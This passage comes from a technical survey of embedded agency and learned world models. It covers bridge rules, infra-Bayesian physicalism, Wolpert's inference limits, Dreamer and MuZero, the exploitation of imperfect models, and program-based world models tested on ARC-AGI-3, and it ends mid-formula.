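The general theorem covers repeated games in which players see every move and know their own payoffs. If each agent's model contains a grain of truth and a grain of uncertainty, the agents approach a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs and observes nothing that contradicts them. If all the agents also start from the same mixture, they approach an embedded equilibrium, in which they share one rule for what a change of action would imply about the others.

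In general environments, where agents have private observations and must learn what earns reward, the guarantee barely constrains how agents behave. In any environment, any set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium if each agent believes that taking any action other than the one its policy chooses would lead to disaster.

### Does self-prediction repair the split?

The best argument for joint beliefs about the agent and its environment is that they predict at least as well as separate beliefs. The joint mixture's total error, averaged over universes by their prior weight, is never larger. The universal prior also links the agent and its environment for any choice of universal computer, because a program that reuses the same code for two agents is shorter than one that describes two unrelated agents. An agent with this prior can use what it knows about itself to predict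 a similar agent in a situation that neither has encountered.

However, an ordinary agent can be built to do the same things. If it starts with ρ(o | h a) as its only hypothesis about the environment, it will choose the same actions as the unlimited joint planner. In the prisoner's dilemma, an ordinary agent will also learn to cooperate if it gives enough weight to the hypothesis that the environment copies its moves. That hypothesis is false, because the agent's move doesn't cause the other player's. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* replies that a universe with two identical agents deserves weight because it is simple, while the copying environment looks ad hoc. This is a good reason to prefer one prior over another, but in giving it the paper concedes that both kinds of agent can reach the same equilibria in general environments.

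An agent that jointly predicts its actions and observations can still fail to learn what untried actions would do. Like AIXI, it can have a dogmatic prior. It can also treat its own departure from habit as evidence that it lives in a bad universe. Thompson sampling might help, but nobody has yet adapted it to joint beliefs and proved that it leads to objectively good equilibria.

The agents in these theorems are also still too large for the worlds they describe. *Embedded Agency* calls for models that fit within their environment, and predicting actions does not make a model any smaller. The agents need an oracle that no computer can fully implement, and agents that model one another must all use the same one. Wyeth and Hutter view reflective oracles favorably, partly because some can be approximated by a program whose answers improve the longer it runs. But they add that such an agent still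 has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear what the theory implies for an agent that improves itself. A neural network trained on actions and observations fits inside the world, but it probably lacks the grain of truth, and it is unknown how much of the theory holds without it.

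## Describing a world that contains the agent

The agents in the last section predict their own actions, but each hypothesis is still a program that outputs actions and observations. It doesn't have to specify where the agent is or what it is made of. By contrast, a physicist's description of a room covers the air, the walls and the robot in the same terms, but leaves out what the robot observes.

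Naturalized induction is the problem of learning a description like the physicist's from a stream of observations alone. *Embedded World-Models*, a web article from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines it as learning models of the world that include the learner. The article credits Caspar Oesterheld with pointing out a type mismatch between "mental stuff" and "physics stuff". A hypothesis about atoms gives no probability for "I see a lit lamp" without a bridge rule, which specifies the events in the described world that appear as the agent's own observations.

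### One world, two bridge rules

An example is a world of eight cells in a ring, numbered 0 to 7 clockwise. Particles start in cells 0, 2 and 6, and each moves one cell clockwise at every step. Cells 3 and 7 each contain a small machine. The two machines are identical and run the same program, and one of them is the agent. At each step, a machine reads "lit" if there is a particle in its cell and "dark" if there isn't, then raises or lowers a flag.

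| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine in cell 3 | dark | lit | dark | lit | dark | lit | dark | dark |
| Machine in cell 7 | dark | lit | dark | dark | dark | lit | dark | lit |

An agent that knows all this can predict the position of every particle forever. But after seeing "dark, lit, dark", it still can't predict its next observation, which will be "lit" if it is in cell 3 and "dark" if it is in cell 7. The two bridge rules describe the same world and fit the same record but predict different next readings.

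Besides location, a bridge rule must specify that a particle counts as "lit", that the agent gets one observation per step, and that its chosen action sets the flag. If the agent can break, the rule must also specify what, if anything, the agent observes afterwards.

Simpler physics can also require a more complicated bridge rule. Suppose the particles never move, and the bridge rule reads cell 3, then cell 2, then cell 1, and so on round the ring. The readings will match the top row of the table forever. An agent that ignores the complexity of its bridge rules could therefore believe in almost any physics. If it insists on very simple bridge rules, it will tend to conclude that the world has the same structure as its observations.

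### A world too large to be a hypothesis

MIRI describes one possible design for such an agent. The agent represents what it knows about itself by introspection separately from what the universe is like, and connects the two with a "bridging hypothesis". MIRI doubts that this is the right structure, partly because it is hard to imagine babies learning that way.

Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, looks for a precise statement of the problem of modeling a world that contains the agent, comparable to Solomonoff's for ordinary prediction, and finds three gaps. First, it is unclear which worlds should count as possible. Most programs don't contain the agent, and nobody has a satisfactory definition of what it means for a program to contain one. Second, it is unclear how to score an agent that can build new sensors or make its surroundings easier to predict.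 Third, the problem requires a definition of simplicity for whole worlds that doesn't assume current physics is correct.

Solomonoff's method relies on the predictor being larger than anything it predicts. Limiting the predictor to programs that a real computer could run doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a predictor runs a million programs for up to 1,000 steps each before every observation. This may take a billion steps, so a program that simulates a world containing the predictor would also need a billion steps between observations, and none of the predictor's programs can run for that long. As Soares points out, such a predictor assigns zero probability to its own existence.

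Realizability, the assumption that the prior gives some weight to the true environment, fails here. *Embedded Agency* explains that without it, a Bayesian predictor's total log loss still exceeds that of any hypothesis h by at most log(1/π(h)), where π(h) is h's prior weight. But the predictor's beliefs may never settle, its probabilities may not match how often things happen, and its estimates of hidden variables and causes may be wrong.

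Suppose a lamp lights at random half the time, but an agent considers only two hypotheses, both wrong, and gives them equal weight. One is that the lamp lights two-thirds of the time, and the other is that it lights one-third of the time. Each "lit" reading doubles the odds in favour of the first hypothesis, and each "dark" reading halves them. After 10,000 readings, one kind will typically outnumber the other by about 100, so the agent will be almost certain of one hypothesis. Later it will become almost certain of the other, and it will keep switching forever. Even so, its total log loss will never be more than one bit worse than that of the better hypothesis.

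A small agent might still be able to store the true laws of physics and the world's starting state, but it couldn't work out all their consequences. *Embedded Agency* calls this logical uncertainty. It is a problem for Bayes' rule, which requires the probability that each hypothesis assigns to an observation. Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, was an early attempt at a theory of reasoning under this kind of uncertainty.

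### Can a universal predictor learn the bridge anyway?

One reply is that Solomonoff's predictor doesn't need a separate bridge rule. Some of its programs simulate the ring and then print whatever is in cell 3, so the predictor can learn the bridge as it would learn any other part of the program. A bridge rule that takes 100 bits to describe adds only about 69 to the upper bound on the predictor's expected total squared error.

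This works for damage that doesn't stop the readings. If paint gets on the detector and every reading becomes "dark", the predictor will make some errors and then adjust. It may even predict the change in advance if its best program simulates the detector along with the particles.

A stone that crushes the machine is a harder case, because the agent gets no readings afterwards. Suppose two programs simulate the ring perfectly, but one prints the contents of cell 3 forever and the other stops printing if the machine breaks. They make the same prediction for every reading the agent will ever receive, so their odds never change, just as the odds of Box and Rival didn't change while the agent pressed only B. If the second program is five bits longer because it has to check for a broken machine, the agent remains 97% sure that it will go on seeing cell 3 after the stone has crushed the machine.

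Experience of smaller injuries could help. Once paint has affected the readings, the agent can rule out programs that ignore the detector's condition. But it still has to extrapolate from paint to stones, and it can't learn from getting this wrong. The convergence theorem also assumes that the agent's memory and calculations remain intact, so it doesn't cover a stone that damages either.

The agent's own thinking can have physical effects too. Soares describes a game in which a box lets an agent take one of ten prizes. The agent could break in and take all ten, but only by doing the enormous calculation needed to reverse a hash. The box has a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. An agent that calculates for hours and then settles for one prize gets nothing, while an agent that picks one prize at once gets it. AIXI's framework can't represent this difference, because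 the environment receives only the agent's actions, which are the same in both cases.

Even when a universal predictor can learn the right bridge, its prior favours some strange alternatives. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) gives the example of a hypothesis that a constant of physics will double if every pixel in the agent's camera turns the same colour. The agent assigns this hypothesis too much probability because the condition takes few extra bits to describe in terms of camera readings. Describing the same event in terms of fundamental physics takes a very long description, because it involves a vast number of particles in a particular device.

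### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

In late 2021 Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory that does without bridge rules. Kosoy discussed it in episode 14 of the podcast AXRP (2022). An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, rather than the single distribution of an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis, and no weights make one distribution in the set more likely than another. The agent chooses the policy whose worst expected loss across the set is smallest.

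A hypothesis that consists of a set of probability distributions can be true even when the agent is too small to describe the world exactly. Suppose every second reading of a lamp is "lit", and the readings in between come from a process too complicated for the agent to model. The hypothesis "every second reading is lit, and the others could be anything" is short, and it is correct because its set includes the true distribution, even though it doesn't identify which one is true.

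The theory also treats the outputs of computations as uncertain. Γ is the set of all conceivable lists of outputs for a finite set of programs that matter to the agent, including its own program run on each possible history. For example, one list might give 63 as the output of 7 × 9 and another might give 16. Φ is the set of possible physical worlds. A hypothesis is a set of joint distributions over Γ and Φ, so it can express how physical events depend on what programs output. Different hypotheses can use different kinds of physics.

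A procedure called the bridge transform uses this to work out which computations the physical world runs. To each pair of output list and physical world, it adds a set α of the output lists compatible with everything in that world. If every list in α gives 63 for 7 × 9, the world runs that computation. If some lists in α give 16, nothing in the world can depend on the answer, so nobody has, for instance, worked it out on a calculator or arranged 63 objects in a seven-by-nine grid.

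The transform accepts a proposed α only if the original hypothesis still permits the same physics when the true list of outputs is replaced with any other list in α. If it does, the physics didn't depend on which of those lists was the true one.

For example, suppose a program outputs either 0 or 1, and the agent does not know which. A lamp lights with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and 0.3 if it is 0. Whatever the output, the lamp has at least a 0.3 chance of being lit and at least a 0.1 chance of being dark, so 0.4 of the probability need not depend on the program. In the remaining 0.6, the lamp is lit if the output is 1 and dark if it is 0. The world therefore runs the program with probability at least 0.6. Kosoy and Appel proved that, in general, the lowest possible probability that the program runs is the total variation distance between the two lamp distributions (0.6 here).

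The transform requires a set of distributions. If a hypothesis were a single distribution, it would already fix the probability of each output, and the substitution test would nearly always fail. Under the transform, the world would then count as running nearly every program.

To find itself in the world, the agent applies the transform to its own program. On the ring, the flags depend on what the program outputs, so the ring runs it on the histories in both cell 3 and cell 7. The agent judges a policy by the consequences of both machines following it. It never has to decide which machine it is, but it also gets no probability that its next reading will be "lit". Infra-Bayesian physicalism replaces the question of what the agent will read next with the question of what its program should do wherever it runs.

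The stone no longer needs special treatment. When it crushes a machine, the ring stops running the program on that machine's later histories. However, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* notes that formal guarantees still require assumptions such as an uncorrupted memory.

Kosoy and Appel also prove that the transform leaves the original beliefs about outputs and physics unchanged, and that it never adds new possibilities when the agent narrows its hypothesis. If the world has a clean boundary between agent and environment, and nothing simulates the agent on histories that didn't happen, every policy gets the same expected loss as in the ordinary infra-Bayesian theory.

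None of this shows that a physicalist agent would learn. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* calls the missing connection to learning theory the biggest gap in the framework. Nobody has proved a regret bound, a limit on how much worse the agent does than the best available policy.

### The monotonicity principle

In the original theory, an agent can establish that the world runs a given computation but can never rule it out, because the computation might be running in detail too fine for the agent's description to capture. Since the agent plans for the worst case, it behaves as though running more computations could never make the world worse, which is called the monotonicity principle. For example, if an agent cares only about its own experiences, and the only possible ones are being in a red room and being in a green room, it must rank having neither (death) as the worst outcome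 and having both as the best, however unpleasant the rooms are.

This objection is serious because most people think some lives are worse than no life. *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* illustrates it with an agent that can give a child an ice cream by creating a person and torturing them for a hundred years. Suppose the harm grows with the square root of the number of identical victims. The first victim adds 1 unit of harm, but after a million, the next adds only 0.0005. The agent assumes the worst about everything it can't see, so it assumes that countless copies of this victim already exist, perhaps inside quarks. It makes no such assumption about ice creams, because they are good, so it judges that the ice cream outweighs the added harm and creates the victim.

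The essay attributes the problem to infra-Bayesianism in general, combined with the view that extra copies matter less and less. A reply below it points out that the argument also depends on the assumption that anything might be running somewhere. Physicalism includes this assumption because it makes the mathematics work well when the agent moves to a more detailed description of the world.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* drops the monotonicity assumption. Its "conservative" bridge transform starts from the cases where the world runs as few computations as the hypothesis allows. The agent can then conclude that some programs aren't running and treat some events as bad.

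The drawback is that narrowing a hypothesis can now add possibilities. Suppose there is only one possible physical world and one program, whose output is either 1 or 2. An agent with no information about either concludes that the world doesn't run the program. If the agent then becomes certain that the output is 1, it concludes that the world does run the program, a possibility it had ruled out. Kosoy and Appel considered a similar repair in 2021, but they expected such reversals to harm the agent's ability to learn in some way.

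### An agent made of cells

In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) start with the physical world and build the agent inside it. Their main example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours. The grid can simulate any computer, so it can also simulate an agent. Predicting a cell's colour k steps ahead requires knowing a block of (2k + 1)² cells, which is 9 cells for one step and 25 for two.

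The agent is an automaton that occupies a finite group of cells. Some cells hold its input, some its output, and the rest its internal state. One function computes the output from the input and the internal state, and another updates the internal state. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if the input cells contain everything outside the automaton that affects its internal state over k steps, then the rest of the grid acts as a POMDP with infinitely many states. The usual description of an agent exchanging actions and observations with an environment is then correct, even though both are parts of the same grid. The description fails if something, such as a stone, can change the internal cells without going through the input.

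The automaton's size limits what it can do. With 20 two-colour cells for its internal state, it has 2²⁰ possible states, or about a million. If its input stays the same, it must return to an earlier state within about a million steps and repeat itself from then on. A larger automaton has more states, but the grid is always larger than the automaton.

This is one way to make precise the big world hypothesis, which Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton put forward in 2024. It holds that the world is bigger than any agent, so an agent may do better to keep adapting its model than to settle on a final one. To measure such adaptation, Lewandowski and colleagues define an agent's interactivity as

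K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour)

Here "behaviour" includes inputs and outputs, and K is Kolmogorov complexity. An agent that repeats itself scores low because its future is simple. An agent that behaves at random also scores low, because its past doesn't help predict its future.

They prove that the highest interactivity an agent can reach depends on its capacity. In a version that replaces K with the agent's own prediction errors, an agent that stops learning falls short of the maximum. This result follows almost directly from the measure, which compares the errors of a predictor that keeps learning with those of a frozen copy. If learning stops, the difference is zero. The result doesn't show that an agent with some other goal would also need to keep learning.

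The experiments used an even simpler setting, in which the agent observed only its own actions. Policies built from deep linear networks sustained their interactivity, and deeper networks reached higher levels of interactivity. Standard nonlinear networks collapsed and produced actions with no predictable structure.

### Questions that no device can answer

Size is not the only limit on an agent inside the world it models. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, proves limits that hold even for an agent with unlimited computing power. Let U be the set of all possible histories of the universe. An inference device is a pair of functions on U: a setup X(u), which includes the question the device is considering, and a conclusion Y(u), which is 1 for "yes" or −1 for "no". Let Γ(u) now stand for some fact about the universe, such as the weather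 at noon. The device infers Γ if, for every possible value γ, there is a setup x such that

whenever X(u) = x, Y(u) = 1 exactly when Γ(u) = γ

Wolpert gives a minimal example with three possible histories:

| History | Setup X | Conclusion Y | Fact Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | yes | 1 |
| b | 2 | no | 1 |
| c | 1 | no | 2 |

With setup 1, the history is a or c, and the device correctly answers "Is Γ equal to 1?" With setup 2, the history must be b, and "no" is the correct answer to "Is Γ equal to 2?" The device therefore infers Γ, although the answer with setup 2 is correct only because that setup guarantees that Γ is 1. The definition counts even accidentally correct answers.

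Even so, every device fails to infer something, such as whether its own answer will be "no". Answering "yes" is wrong because the answer isn't "no", and answering "no" is wrong because it is. Wolpert applies this to Laplace's demon, an imaginary intellect that could predict the whole future from the present state of the universe. Suppose we ask the demon whether the universe at noon will be in a state that follows from its answering "no". No demon inside the universe can answer correctly, even in a finite, deterministic world without chaos. Adding a second demon doesn't help, because the two together form a single device that also has a question it can't answer correctly.

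Wolpert describes the proofs as almost trivial, and this one guarantees only that each device has at least one thing it cannot predict. An agent on the ring could still predict every particle. The theorem also does not prevent a different device from correctly predicting the demon's answer.

Two devices can't infer each other's conclusions if they are distinguishable, meaning that any setup of one can occur alongside any setup of the other. Suppose Bob has to say whether Alice will answer "yes", while Alice has to say whether Bob will answer "no". Bob is right only if their answers match, and Alice is right only if they differ, so they can't both be right. In any group of mutually distinguishable devices, at most one can infer the conclusions of all the others.

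## Neural simulators: Dreamer and MuZero

Wolpert proved that every device fails on some question, but an agent learning a video game will rarely need to answer that question. Most engineers who build such agents return to treating the agent as separate from its environment, and train a neural network to imitate the environment channel. Given a history and a chosen action, the network produces a simulated result, which the agent can use to practise without the real game or robot. Unlike L* on a finite machine, these networks are not guaranteed to find the right model, but they can learn from camera images, for which L*'s observation table would be unworkable.

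### How Dreamer builds its simulator

Dreamer is a series of agents by Danijar Hafner and colleagues. *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*, by Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, describes the third version and appeared in *Nature* in 2025. Their 2023 preprint, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describes the model in detail.

At each step the model holds a recurrent state hₜ, a list of numbers that stands in for the history, and a latent variable zₜ, a random code for the current observation. It updates them like this:

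hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

zₜ is drawn from q(z | hₜ, oₜ) when there is an observation oₜ

zₜ is drawn from p(z | hₜ) when there isn't

The encoder q uses the image to produce the code zₜ, while the dynamics predictor p predicts the code without the image. To simulate an experiment, the agent feeds in its chosen actions and uses p at every step. Other networks use hₜ and zₜ to predict the image, the reward rₜ, and a flag cₜ for whether the episode continues.

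The random draw matters when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose pressing A on the three-state box has an even chance of lighting the lamp. A network trained to give one best guess might predict a half-lit lamp, which never occurs. Dreamer's model can draw either "lit" or "dark" and feed the result into the next recurrent state, so the rest of the imagined run can stay consistent with it.

All these networks train together on stretches of recorded experience, to minimise the expected value of

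Σₜ [ L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 L_rep ]

where

L_pred = −ln p(oₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(cₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

L_dyn = max(1, KL[ sg(q(zₜ | hₜ, oₜ)) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ) ])

L_rep = max(1, KL[ q(zₜ | hₜ, oₜ) ‖ sg(p(zₜ | hₜ)) ])

The prediction loss, L_pred, is large when the model gives a low probability to the image, reward or flag that came next. It forces the code to carry information about the observation. The other two terms measure the KL divergence between the encoder's code and the predictor's guess. They differ in which side the stop-gradient, "sg", holds fixed during training. L_dyn moves the guess towards the code, so the model learns what actions do. L_rep moves the code towards the guess, which makes codes easier to predict. L_rep has a small weight because too large a weight would make the encoder drop details that matter.

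Codes that carry no information are the easiest to predict, so training may favor them, as with predictive states. The "max(1, …)" reduces this risk by switching off both terms when the divergence falls below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits).

### Training a policy on imagined runs

Dreamer's policy learns only from imagined runs, each of which starts from a recorded moment and lasts 16 steps. A second network, the critic, estimates the rewards that would come after the run ends. The return at each step is

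Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ[(1 − λ)vₜ + λRₜ₊₁]

where vₜ is the critic's estimate and λ sets how much to rely on it. Dreamer uses γ = 0.997, so a reward 230 steps away still counts half as much as an immediate one, and the critic has to account for most of that stretch. The policy becomes more likely to repeat actions whose return beat the critic's estimate. Meanwhile the agent keeps acting in the real environment, without looking ahead, and adds what happens to the training data.

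Hafner and colleagues ran this agent with the same settings on more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots and 3D mazes, and it outperformed specialised methods across a wide range of them. On a set of 30 tasks in 3D environments, it did better after 100 million frames than two earlier agents did after a billion.

Dreamer's best-known result comes from Minecraft, where a player has to gather materials and make a series of tools before mining a diamond. Experts need 20 to 30 minutes to do this, according to Scientific American (2025). Dreamer learned from scratch, without human examples, and received rewards only for obtaining each of 12 items along the way. Every trained agent found a diamond within 100 million steps, which took nine days on one GPU, though the researchers had made blocks break faster than in the ordinary game.

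Tests of the agent's training signals showed that most of its performance came from learning to reproduce observations, and much less from predicting rewards and values.

### Practising inside recorded play

Dreamer 3 could test its model's mistaken predictions by playing the game, but its successor, Dreamer 4, could not. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded human play, including the players' mouse and keyboard actions. The agent first learned to predict the video, then learned to imitate the players, and finally practised inside its own model.

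Dreamer 4 played 1,000 hour-long episodes, each in a new world. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. A policy that imitated the same players, built on Google's pretrained vision-language model Gemma 3, made an iron pickaxe in 11% and never found a diamond. Practice in its world model also made Dreamer 4 faster and more reliable than imitation alone did.

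So an agent can improve on recorded behaviour without new trials, at least when the recordings show people doing many different things. The design also guards against some of the confusions described in the first section. The policy receives the current task, such as "mine iron", but the part of the network that predicts video doesn't. Otherwise the model might learn that iron tends to appear when the task is to mine it. The model also learns its predictions from a uniform sample of the recordings, because favouring successful stretches would make those predictions too optimistic.

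A more direct test of Dreamer 4's model is to let a person choose the actions. A human player tried 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat, and completed 14, compared with five in Oasis, a rival model. After the player placed a few blocks, Oasis would add large structures that nobody had built, so it seems to have learned players' habits along with the rules of the game. Dreamer 4 can use only the last 9.6 seconds of play, so it may forget what is behind the player.

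The model needed action labels for only a small part of the video. With labels for 100 of the 2,541 hours, it got between 85% and 100% of the benefit of having them all, depending on the measure of image accuracy. In another test, the labels came only from the game's ordinary world, and the model saw the two other dimensions, the Nether and the End, only in unlabelled video. It still got 76% to 80% of the benefit in those dimensions, which shows that what it had learned about actions in the ordinary world carried over to them.

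In October 2026 a different kind of agent beat Dreamer 4's diamond record. Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, introduced Mirror, which predicts the video an expert would see next and then works out which action would produce it. Trained on recorded play, it found diamonds in 5.5% of 128 episodes. The two designs split the same joint probability in different ways:

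p(o, a | h) = p(o | h, a) × π(a | h) = p(o | h) × p(a | h, o)

Dreamer 4 learns the first pair of factors and Mirror the second. Computing p(o | h, a) from Mirror's factors requires dividing by π(a | h), the probability that the expert takes that action, which is impossible if the probability is zero. Mirror's video planner can therefore show how to make a pickaxe but not what would happen if the player did something no expert does. Mirror's higher score isn't evidence that it models the environment better, and it also started from a much larger video model (14 billion parameters, against Dreamer 4's two billion).

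Collecting diamonds in Minecraft is no longer hard for AI in general. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) describes language-model agents that finished the whole game by writing programs. The diamond task is still useful for comparing agents that learn to play from the screen.

### A model that predicts only what matters for reward

MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, learns its model by predicting "future rewards, values and actions" (*Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, 2021), without reproducing observations. One network turns the current observation into an internal state. A second takes an internal state and an action and returns the next internal state and a reward. A third takes an internal state and returns its value and a set of action probabilities, called the policy prior.

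In training, MuZero runs the model along a recorded sequence of actions for K steps and adds up the errors in the reward, value and policy prior at each step. The target for the policy prior is the set of choices MuZero made after searching. To act, MuZero searches the model for good sequences of actions, guided by the policy prior and the values. It reached superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi with this method, and state-of-the-art scores on Atari games.

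MuZero relies on value equivalence, the idea that a model is good enough for planning if every policy earns the same reward in the model as in the environment. If the three-state box had a second lamp that never affected the reward, a value-equivalent model could ignore it. The agent would have less to learn, but it couldn't use the model to predict what that lamp does.

In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested whether MuZero's model is value-equivalent. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole), 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, then compared predicted rewards with real ones. Even for the agent's own policy, the predictions were close only over short runs. The errors grew steadily over the full length the model had been run in training, which was 10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout.

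They then tested the model on every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four in the other games. The less likely MuZero was to take a sequence, the worse its model predicted the reward. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also made large errors on the better policies that the agent learned later. Such errors seriously limit planning, because a planner can't find a good policy if its model evaluates that policy wrongly.

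He and colleagues tested this by removing the policy prior, so that the search considered all actions equally. This search worked when it used the true rules of the game, but with MuZero's model it did much worse in Cart Pole and failed completely in the other two games. The policy prior normally hides the problem by steering the search towards familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. He and colleagues suspect that much of MuZero's success comes from the model helping it represent values and policies, and less from planning anything new.

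### Errors that grow, and policies that find them

An imagined run feeds each prediction into the next. If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong and the run never recovers, a 16-step run goes wrong 15% of the time and a 100-step run 63% of the time. As with PSRs, this compounding error gets worse once a run leaves the training data.

A policy that trains in the model can also learn to exploit the model's errors. Suppose 100 plans are equally good, and the model's estimate of each is off by a random amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The plan that looks best will seem about 0.25 better than it is. With 10,000 plans the gap is nearly 0.4, so a more thorough search leads to a larger overestimate. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows a robot arm that grasps an object in its model's simulation but misses it in reality.

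*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines the problem precisely. Let J(π) be the reward that policy π expects in the real environment, and Ĵ(π) the reward it expects in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies such that

Ĵ(π) > Ĵ(π′) but J(π′) > J(π)

If the agent may use any policy, including ones that change over time, a model that ranks policies even slightly differently from the environment must rank some pair in the opposite order. The theorem excludes cases where all policies earn the same. It doesn't show that training will find such a pair, or that the loss will be large.

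The clearest evidence that strong agents can have poor models comes from Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*. They trained five agents in the usual way, alternating between real play and practice in the model. Then they froze each finished model, trained a new policy from scratch entirely inside it, and tried that policy in the real game. Pong scores run from −21 to 21:

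| Agent | Original policy | New policy trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Lu and colleagues trained each agent only once, but DreamerV3's new policies did worse in 23 of the 26 Atari games, and STORM's did worse in all 26.

Each model looked fine when its own agent was playing. When an outside player took over, balls vanished or changed direction in mid-air, and the paddle sometimes failed to respond.

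### Short runs, ensembles and fresh data

The simplest remedy is to keep imagined runs short. The 2026 exploitability paper gives this some theoretical support by deriving a "safe horizon" within which a model can't be exploited beyond a chosen tolerance. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares policies trained on runs of different lengths and finds that if the model predicts one step at a time, performance clearly drops as runs get longer. A model that predicts the whole sequence at once largely avoids this drop.

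How long imagined runs can usefully be depends on the model. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (November 2026), longer imagined runs gave better robot policies within the range tested. A comparison model in the same paper had badly corrupted predictions by step 100 on all three of the longest tasks shown. Another option is to start runs just before a difficult step such as a grasp, as WoVR does for some of its imagined runs, so that errors have less time to build up.

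An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same data. Their predictions tend to agree where there was plenty of data and differ elsewhere, so disagreement is a sign that a prediction may be unreliable. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, tried a version that needs less computation on a model built like Dreamer 4. They ran one network several times with different random noise and measured how much the results varied, relative to how much was moving in the scene. This measure had a correlation of about 0.80 with the model's real error. However, a lamp that lights at random would also make the results vary, even if the network modeled the lamp perfectly, whereas separately trained networks could all agree that the chance was one half.

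An agent can use such warnings to avoid doubtful predictions. *HaWMPO* (2026) penalises parts of an imagined run that seem badly hallucinated, and Dreamer 4 penalises its policy for straying far from what the recorded players did. These penalties reduce the effect of wrong predictions, but the model learns nothing about the actions the agent avoids.

An agent needs fresh data as its policy improves. A fixed simulator fails most often in situations that only the improved policy reaches, according to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026). WoVR therefore trains its model on 1,500 real runs, improves the policy inside that model, and then collects 1,000 more real runs with the new policy to correct the model. On a set of simulated robot tasks, average success rose from 40.5% to 69.5%. A rival method that used all 2,500 runs to train a fixed model reached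 50.9%, and training directly on 2,500 real runs reached 44.6%. WoVR also used a better video model, so fresh data doesn't account for its whole advantage. Lu and colleagues isolated the effect of fresh data by freezing models partway through training. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, TWISTER got slightly worse, Simulus did not get worse, and STORM showed no consistent trend.

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* concludes that none of the remedies eliminates compounding error. The data the agent collects also matters. Hansen and Wang gave their model 50 new runs on each of ten unfamiliar tasks, then used it to plan and scored the results from 0 to 1. The score was 0.276 with no new data. It rose to 0.325 with runs on which the model predicted it would hallucinate, and to 0.362 with runs of human play. Runs of random actions lowered it to 0.228.

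## Writing the model as a program: Schema and ARC-AGI-3

Neural simulators need a lot of experience, and nobody can trace a failed prediction to a faulty rule among their millions of connection strengths. An agent can instead write its model as a computer program. A rule such as "a key changes colour when it touches this tile" takes a few lines of code, applies to every tile of that kind, and makes exact predictions that the agent can check against its record. Finding the right program is difficult. Solomonoff's predictor weighs every possible program, which no computer can do, so a practical system has to come up with a few good candidates.

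In 2019 Richard Evans and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the Apperception Engine, which searched for a short logic program that would generate a given sequence of observations. Such searches slow down rapidly as the programs get longer. Language models can shorten this search because they have been trained on a lot of code and can propose plausible rules. In WorldCoder, which Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis introduced in 2024, a language model writes an environment's rules in Python. The model revises the rules to agree with the agent's experience and favours optimistic rules, under which some plan would earn a reward.

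WorldCoder calls the language model within a fixed learning procedure and typically starts from a ready-made description of the environment's state. In *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the language model must instead identify the objects from raw observations and decide when to experiment, when to plan and when to rewrite the program.

### Games without instructions

Schema's main test is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes games in which the player sees a 64 × 64 grid in up to 16 colours and has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do, what the shapes represent or how to win. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine what the player has learned or add something new.

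The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, so that players would need only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it the first time they saw it.

The score, called relative human action efficiency (RHAE), compares the agent's number of actions with that of first-time human players. Let aₗ be the agent's actions on level l, and hₗ the median for the people who completed that level. The score for a game is

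Σ l × min(1.15, (hₗ/aₗ)²) / Σ l

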